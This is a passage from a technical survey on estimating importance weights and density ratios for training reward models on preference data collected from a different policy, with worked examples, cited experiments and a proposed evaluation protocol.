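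On nine regression datasets, Cortes and colleagues found that cluster weights always gave a lower error than no weights, but kernel mean matching gave a higher error than no weights on four. The experiment favored reweighting, because they tried ten sampling biases per dataset and kept the one where perfect weights helped most. Poorly estimated weights could therefore be worse than none even where perfect weights would have helped a lot.

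Parameters fitted with known weights typically have errors that shrink as 1/√n. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) point out in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that the errors of estimated ratios usually shrink more slowly and carry over into the weighted loss, so the fitted parameters may also converge more slowly. At n^(−1/3), one of the rates they consider, the error at 10,000 samples is of the order of 0.05, compared with 0.01 at 1/√n.

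Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their near-optimal rate for unbounded ratios by using a large unlabeled sample. A developer can sample as many responses from π as needed, but can't get more from μ if the source is no longer available.

Kato and colleagues instead add a second model, f̂, which predicts the outcome directly. For preference pairs f̂ would predict the probability that the judge chooses y1. Their formulas are for squared error, but the same construction works for the Bradley–Terry loss and comes out simpler. The developer minimizes

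average over π's pairs of ℓ(θ; f̂) − average over μ's pairs of ŵ · (c − f̂) · (R(x, y1) − R(x, y2))

where ℓ(θ; f̂) = −f̂ log p − (1 − f̂) log(1 − p). The first average fits the reward model to fresh pairs from π with predicted labels. The second uses the recorded labels to correct the predictions. If f̂ is right, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in f̂. The method is therefore called doubly robust, and the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors.

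In the two-type example, suppose f̂ predicts 0.75 for A, which is 0.05 too low, and 0.45 for B, which is 0.05 too high. Its average prediction on π's pairs is 0.51. With the saturated weights, the correction is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.05 = −0.01, so the estimated win rate is 0.50. The correct value is 0.48, and the saturated weights alone gave 0.533.

Even if f̂ predicts the judges well on π's pairs, the developer may not be able to use it as the reward model. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and f̂ can be a model that reads both responses together and only predicts which would win. Such a model can represent circular preferences. But it has to extrapolate from μ's pairs to π's just as a reward model does, so the two errors may be large in the same places.

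Kato and colleagues' simulations use two inputs, 1,000 labeled examples and 500 unlabeled ones from the target. In the first setting the outcome is a quadratic function of the inputs, and the misspecified model is linear. The noise alone gives a mean squared error of 1:

| Method | misspecified model | correctly specified model |
|---|---|---|
| no weights | 7.30 | 1.01 |
| estimated weights | 3.82 | 1.02 |
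| doubly robust | 3.09 | 1.08 |

Weights nearly halved the error of the misspecified model and slightly raised that of the correct one, as the formula predicts. A flexible regression without weights had an error of 1.03, lower than any version of the misspecified model. Kato and colleagues attribute most of the doubly robust method's advantage to the flexible model inside it. In a second setting with yes-or-no outcomes, which resemble preference labels more closely, weights did not help the misspecified model, whose error was 0.194 without them and 0.195 with them.

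### Networks trained close to zero loss

The derivations above assume a minimum at which the gradients from different pairs cancel. A large network may never reach such a minimum, because it can fit every training label at once. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found across a range of architectures and datasets that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that this effect faded over later epochs as long as the network could separate the training data.

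The logistic loss explains why. Let m be the margin of a pair, the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. For large m the loss is close to e^(−m), so the weighted loss is

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 4 has the same effect as a margin that is 1.39 lower. If the network separates the data, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, and the fixed offset of 1.39 matters less as they grow. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that, in theory, a network trained long enough with the weighted loss reaches the same configuration as one trained without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, connect this fading effect of the weights to the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to settle on one particular solution among the many that fit the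 data.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's work with small models on two-dimensional toy data and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with unbalanced classes. It found the same pattern and questions whether importance weighting is useful for deep networks at all. If that were true of reward models, the ratios would hardly matter, whether exact or estimated.

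Because judges disagree, reward models usually do not reach zero loss. If judges prefer the longer response 80% of the time, a model that predicts this rate has an average loss of 0.50 on such pairs. In the two-type example, the best possible average loss on the recorded data is 0.53. A training loss far below that would mean the model had memorized individual votes. A network can do this, particularly if each prompt has only one pair and the data contain no cycles, but a developer who watches the loss on held-out pairs would normally stop training before then.

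Ackermann and colleagues always labeled the higher-scoring response as the winner instead of sampling the label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so their data lack this safeguard. A large enough reward model could score every winner in such data above the loser, and then the effect of even much stronger weights than theirs would fade with further training.

The effect of preference weights should also fade more slowly than that of the class weights in these experiments. Class weights might differ by a factor of 10, which is an offset of 2.3 in the margin. For pairs of 200 tokens at a divergence of 10 nats per response, the log-weights have a standard deviation of 6.3, so the margins would have to grow far beyond that before the weights stopped mattering. A pair with a weight of e⁻²⁰ contributes a gradient about 500 million times smaller than it would with a weight of 1. No realistic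 training run is long enough to make up for that, so in practice the weight removes the pair from the data. An error of a few nats in such a log-weight makes no difference, but an error that wrongly removes a pair has a lasting effect.

There are at least three ways to keep the weights effective. Stopping early is the simplest, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* cites evidence that reweighting helps in the first phase of training even when it makes no difference in the end. An L2 penalty keeps the margins finite. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, but dropout did not. They consider the L2 penalty the wrong tool because practitioners don't know how strong it must be to produce the intended weighting.

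The third way is to change the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes work on the vector scaling loss, which adjusts the model's outputs by class instead of only multiplying the loss. Multiplying the margin by a factor keeps its effect however large the margins become, unlike adding an offset. The method is for unbalanced classes, so a developer would still have to decide how to turn a density ratio into such a factor.

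*Thumb on the Scale* studies retraining only a network's last layer, where there are fewer parameters than examples and the data are not separable. This may be the most natural setting for reweighted reward models, because a reward model's last layer has a few thousand parameters and a preference dataset can have hundreds of thousands of pairs. If a developer freezes the rest of the network and refits only this layer, the model can't fit every vote, so the likelihood ratios and any errors in them still affect the result.

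Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, address a different problem, that importance weighting often does worse with deep models and complex data. Their method re-estimates the weights in every batch from the network's current features or losses. It uses a few quick gradient steps instead of an exact solution, which would soon be out of date because the features change after every network update.

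The method needs a small labeled sample from the target distribution. For preference data, that means new comparisons between π's responses, which importance weighting was supposed to make unnecessary. Collecting a few hundred might be feasible, and the developer could also use them to test directly whether the weighted reward model predicts the judges' choices better than the unweighted one.

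## Comparing the two where the true ratio is known

An estimated ratio sometimes gives better results than the exact one. The evidence comes from off-policy evaluation, where researchers judge a new policy from records of an old one. In a simulation, researchers know the old policy's probabilities, which form the ratio's denominator, so they can compare the results of using them with the results of using a model fitted to the records. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) made this comparison in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* and often found a lower error with the fitted policy.

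They fitted the policy by maximum likelihood to the same trajectories (records of whole episodes) that they then reweighted. The last column compares the mean squared error of the estimated reward with the error from the true policy:

| Task | fitted model | repetitions | error with the fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid world | counts of actions in each state | 100 | lower for all three estimators shown |
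| five-state chain | counts, with or without earlier steps | 200 | lower with enough data; with little data, lower only without earlier steps |
| point moving to a goal | linear regression | 200 | lower for two estimators, about equal for the one that divides by the total weight |
| Hopper robot | neural network | 200 | lower |
| HalfCheetah robot | neural network | 200 | lower, but not significantly |

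The gain depended on fitting the policy to the same data that was reweighted. When Hanna and colleagues fitted the grid-world policy to a separate set of trajectories, the error was high for small samples and only approached that of the true policy as the data grew. Fitting to both sets together also gave high error for small samples, but the error then fell faster than the true policy's. Only fitting to the reweighted data alone beat the true policy at every sample size. That method also helped when the old and new policies were identical, where every exact weight is 1.

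If the fitted class of models contains the true policy, the estimate with the fitted policy provably converges to the correct value and, for large samples, has variance no greater than that of the estimate with the true policy. In small samples, the estimate with the fitted policy is biased, and these results don't establish how its variance compares.

In the robot experiments, which used 400 trajectories per repetition, the results were sensitive to how the network was fitted. On Hopper, the network with the best held-out loss gave less error than the true policy, but a smaller network with a worse held-out loss gave about 25% less error than that. Early in training the fitted probabilities were too low, so the weights and the estimated reward were too high. Later the network overfitted and the estimate became too low. The error was smallest slightly before overfitting began, partly because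 the estimate crossed the correct value there. A reward model would not benefit from this crossing, since multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change its fit.

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Hanna and colleagues trace it to work on treatment effects, including Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), who weighted each outcome by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment received. Hanna and colleagues' variance result follows from a general one for Monte Carlo integration by Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007).

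### Why a fitted denominator can win

Suppose μ writes response A or response B with probability 0.5 each, and π writes A with probability 0.8. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so π's true average is 0.8. Ten draws from μ happen to contain six As. The table also includes a denominator fitted to ten other draws, which happened to contain four As:

| Denominator for A and B | weight of A | weight of B | estimated average | after dividing by the total weight |
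|---|---|---|---|---|
| true: 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| fitted to these draws: 0.6, 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| fitted to other draws: 0.4, 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The exact weights correct for the difference between π and μ but leave the surplus A in place. A denominator fitted to the same sample reflects that surplus, so dividing by it removes the surplus too. Fitting the denominator to other draws leaves the surplus in place and adds the chance error of those draws.

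Dividing by the total weight already removes most of the error from the exact weights, which may be why the choice of denominator for the likelihood ratio made little difference to estimators that do this in the point-and-goal task. Fitting a reward model is also unaffected by the total weight, so it has less to gain from a fitted denominator than plain averages do.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a one-step problem like this, the fitted denominator makes the estimate doubly robust. The estimate implicitly predicts each action's value from its recorded average, then uses the weights only to correct that prediction. In longer problems, letting the fitted policy depend on more of the history than the true policy did further lowers the variance but raises the bias in small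 samples.

### Whether the gain carries over to text

Preference data offer almost nothing to count. If each response appears once, the average recorded for it is its own outcome. The estimate with the best possible fit to the sample then reduces to

Σ π(y|x) · (recorded outcome of y), summed over the distinct recorded responses

In the example, A and B were the only responses π could write, so the sum was exactly right. If a prompt has two recorded responses, each with a log-probability of −60 under π, the sum covers 2e⁻⁶⁰ of π's output. A proxy that fits the sample perfectly therefore corrects no chance error and only reduces the weights to π's probabilities, as a memorizing proxy does.

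A dataset can still contain too many responses of one kind by chance. Suppose a kind of pair makes up 0.1% of what μ produces and 50% of what π produces, so its correct weight is 500. A dataset of 278,496 pairs, the size of Ackermann and colleagues', would contain about 278 of them, give or take 17. With 17 too many, exact weights would give this kind 51.5% of the total weight instead of 50%. A simple classifier that estimated the kind's share from the same data could remove that error. But 17 pairs in 278 is 6%, so misjudging the log-ratio by 0.06 nats would introduce an error just as large, and estimated log-ratios for text can easily be wrong by a nat or more.

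The theory offers little reassurance at this scale. Zhou and colleagues bound the error that remains beyond the variance by a term proportional to

C^(2T) / (n^(3/2) · ε²)

where T is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories, C a limit on the one-step ratio, and ε the smallest probability that the fitted models give any action. With C = 1.1 and 200 tokens, C^(2T) is about 4 × 10¹⁶. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε is at most 1/50,000, which contributes another factor of at least 2.5 billion. This is only an upper bound, so the bias may be small, but the proof doesn't establish that it is.

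For a language-model proxy, then, it is still better to fit on some prompts and score others. This gives up a correction that probably helps little, but it avoids memorization, which can change weights by factors of a million. Tasks with one-word answers or a few fixed options are an exception, because their responses repeat often enough to count.

### Averaging the ratio over features

Estimated ratios have a second possible advantage. If w̄ is the average weight that a perfect classifier on features f returns, the variance of the exact weight splits into

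Var(w) = Var(w̄) + average of Var(w | f)

The last term can't be negative, so averaging never raises the variance and can greatly reduce it. The 200-token pairs had a log-weight variance of 8, which left 93 effective pairs out of 278,496. If features account for a quarter of that variance and the rest is independent of them, w̄ has a log-variance of 2, and the effective number of pairs rises to about 37,700.

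Off-policy evaluation already uses averages of this kind. Liu and colleagues note in their 2018 work on balanced representations that ratios of marginal action probabilities vary less than full importance weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that conditioning an averaged ratio on a longer history raises the error in large samples, and that conditioning it on the whole history gives the full product of ratios again. The averages are unbiased in their setting because the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.

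A language model has no such compact state, because the next token can depend on all the text before it. The averaging therefore has to discard part of the text, and the fit is correct only if, as before, neither the judges' preferences nor the reward model's scores depend on the discarded details.

### Evidence from reward models and language models

*Beyond IPS* comes closest to a direct comparison for reward models. Its advertising simulator has 10,000 users and 1,000 ads, and the ranking policies are simple enough that the true ratios can be computed. The classifier's ratios had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the true ones. But where the policies overlapped least, a reward model with classifier weights picked the best of up to six policies in 81% of trials, against 67% for the unweighted model. The weights also reduced the average error in the estimated policy values from 7.2% to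 2.65%. None of the six methods compared used the true ratios, so the result doesn't show how much better exact weights would have done.

No study since the start of 2025 appears to have hidden a known language model's log-probabilities, estimated the ratio and compared the estimate with the exact value. The nearest is *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), which estimates how often people prefer one model's answers using labels on another model's answers. It assumes the log-probabilities are unavailable and uses classifier ratios in its baselines. Liu and colleagues (2026), working on language-model agents, avoid the ratio by simulating what the new agent would do.

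Two baselines in *OTROPE* differ only in how they weight the human labels. Both use the labels to correct the average verdict of small AI judges, but one weights them equally and the other weights them by the classifier's ratios. The classifier weights gave the lower error in only three of eight settings. For GPT-4 with one way of combining the judges, the error in the win rate was 0.088 with the classifier weights and 0.086 with equal weights. Either the ratios were poor or the overlap was too small even for exact ratios, and it is impossible to tell which without log-probabilities.

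Xiang and colleagues' own method also reweights the labels, but chooses weights that bring the old answers close to the new ones in a space of text embeddings. Its error in the same setting was 0.049. In their simulated data, the shift runs along a single direction and the embedding includes exactly that direction, so averaging loses nothing. A developer working with real text doesn't know in advance which features capture the shift this completely.

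### A test for preference data

Chen and colleagues write that true ratios for whole sequences are "almost never available" in benchmarks. Text sampled from a language model is an exception, because the sampler can record the probability of every token. Ackermann and colleagues have such data, so a test could reuse their setup:

1. Sample preference pairs from a known μ and store the log-probabilities where the estimation code can't read them. Draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a large reward model, so that a network can't simply separate winners from losers.
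2. Train π with reinforcement learning and save it at, say, 0.5, 2 and 10 nats from μ.
3. At each distance, compute weights in several ways: exactly, with a classifier, with a proxy fitted on other prompts, with a proxy corrected by a classifier, and from π's probabilities alone. Add a set with every weight equal to 1.
4. Flatten each set to the same effective sample size, because raw exact weights at 10 nats would leave only a few pairs.
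5. Fit reward models of several sizes with each set of weights, and score them on new pairs from π that the large model has labeled.

Equal weights are an essential baseline because an estimate can match the exact ratio closely even when neither improves on equal weighting. The comparison must also cover several model sizes, because a model flexible enough to fit the preferences everywhere hardly depends on the weights.

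Scoring on new pairs also takes much less compute than repeating reinforcement learning. The spread across seeds in Ackermann and colleagues' two-stage runs was 2.9 points, so it would take about 17 runs with each of two kinds of weight for a 2-point difference between them to be twice its standard error. With 10,000 new pairs, the standard error of a reward model's accuracy is less than half a point.

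### Checks without the true ratio

**The average weight.** Correct weights average 1 over μ's pairs, and a poor proxy usually fails this test while π is still close to μ. In the earlier case where π equals μ and the proxy's log-weights are too large by 1 nat per pair on average, the average weight would be e², or about 7.4. The test is less useful once π has moved far from μ, because even exact ratios can then average well below 1 in a finite sample. Weights rescaled to average 1 pass automatically, as does a classifier that learned nothing and returns 1 for every response.

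The average should also be 1 for each prompt, and checking this would expose a missing normalizer that differs between prompts. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so the developer has to average over groups of similar prompts and will miss errors that cancel within a group. A proxy can also be tested at different text lengths. Chen and colleagues point out that the true ratio of a text's opening averages 1 at every length, while a learned ratio need not. If a proxy's average is near 1 for the first 20 tokens and drifts afterwards, the error enters after token 20. The ratios of short openings also have the least variance, so the test is most reliable there.

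One check is to compare weighted averages over the recorded responses with plain averages over new responses from π, which should match. This only covers the statistics the developer chooses. In the earlier example with short, long, polite and rude responses, weighting by length alone reproduces π's lengths exactly but makes 20% of the responses rude instead of 10%. The most relevant statistics are those that enter the reward model's gradient, such as the activations of its last layer and the difference in reward within a pair.

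*Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2020) shows that choosing a classifier's features and loss amounts to choosing which statistics its weights will balance. The test should therefore include statistics that the classifier didn't use. A mismatch can mean that the weights are wrong or that the data lack some of what π generates, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. It also can't detect a change in the judges, because it doesn't use the labels.

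The weights also affect precision. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 40 tokens, the weighted average length is accurate to about 0.2 tokens with 37,700 effective responses and to about 4 tokens with 93.

A low effective sample size is a warning whether or not the weights are right, because the fit then depends on few pairs. A high one can be misleading. When *Beyond IPS* removed the ad features from its classifier in steps, the estimated effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the full sample, although the policies hadn't changed. The weights' rank correlation with the true ratios fell from 0.47 to 0.24 once two thirds of the features were removed, and with all of them removed every weight was the same. Choosing the weighting method with the highest effective sample size would have selected the classifier with no ad features.

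A calibration check can show that a classifier's probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, but it can't show that the classifier is missing information. For example, a classifier that always returns 0.5 on balanced classes is perfectly calibrated. In *Beyond IPS*, omitting the calibration step hardly changed any result, while removing features made results clearly worse.

Held-out loss is more informative for comparing classifiers. Arbour and colleagues bound the bias and variance of the weighted estimate by how far the classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The developer doesn't know the lowest possible loss, so a high held-out loss can mean either that the classifier is poor or that π and μ are similar. Comparisons by held-out loss can also mislead, at least for fitted policies. In Hanna and colleagues' Hopper experiment, the network with the best held-out loss didn't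 give the best estimate.

Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, estimated a sound classifier's accuracy from labeled subsets of 1,620 recordings. For randomly chosen subsets the correct weights are all 1, but two of their three ratio estimators slightly overestimated the accuracy when the subsets were small.

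A developer can set up the same situation with preference data if one source wrote both responses in each pair. They pick one response per pair at random, label it as π's, and train the classifier to separate the two groups. The true ratio is 1, so any spread in the resulting weights is estimation noise. If the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise would reduce the effective sample size to about 61% of the number of pairs. Passing this test doesn't guarantee good ratios once π has moved, because a classifier that is accurate between identical sources can still saturate between distant ones.
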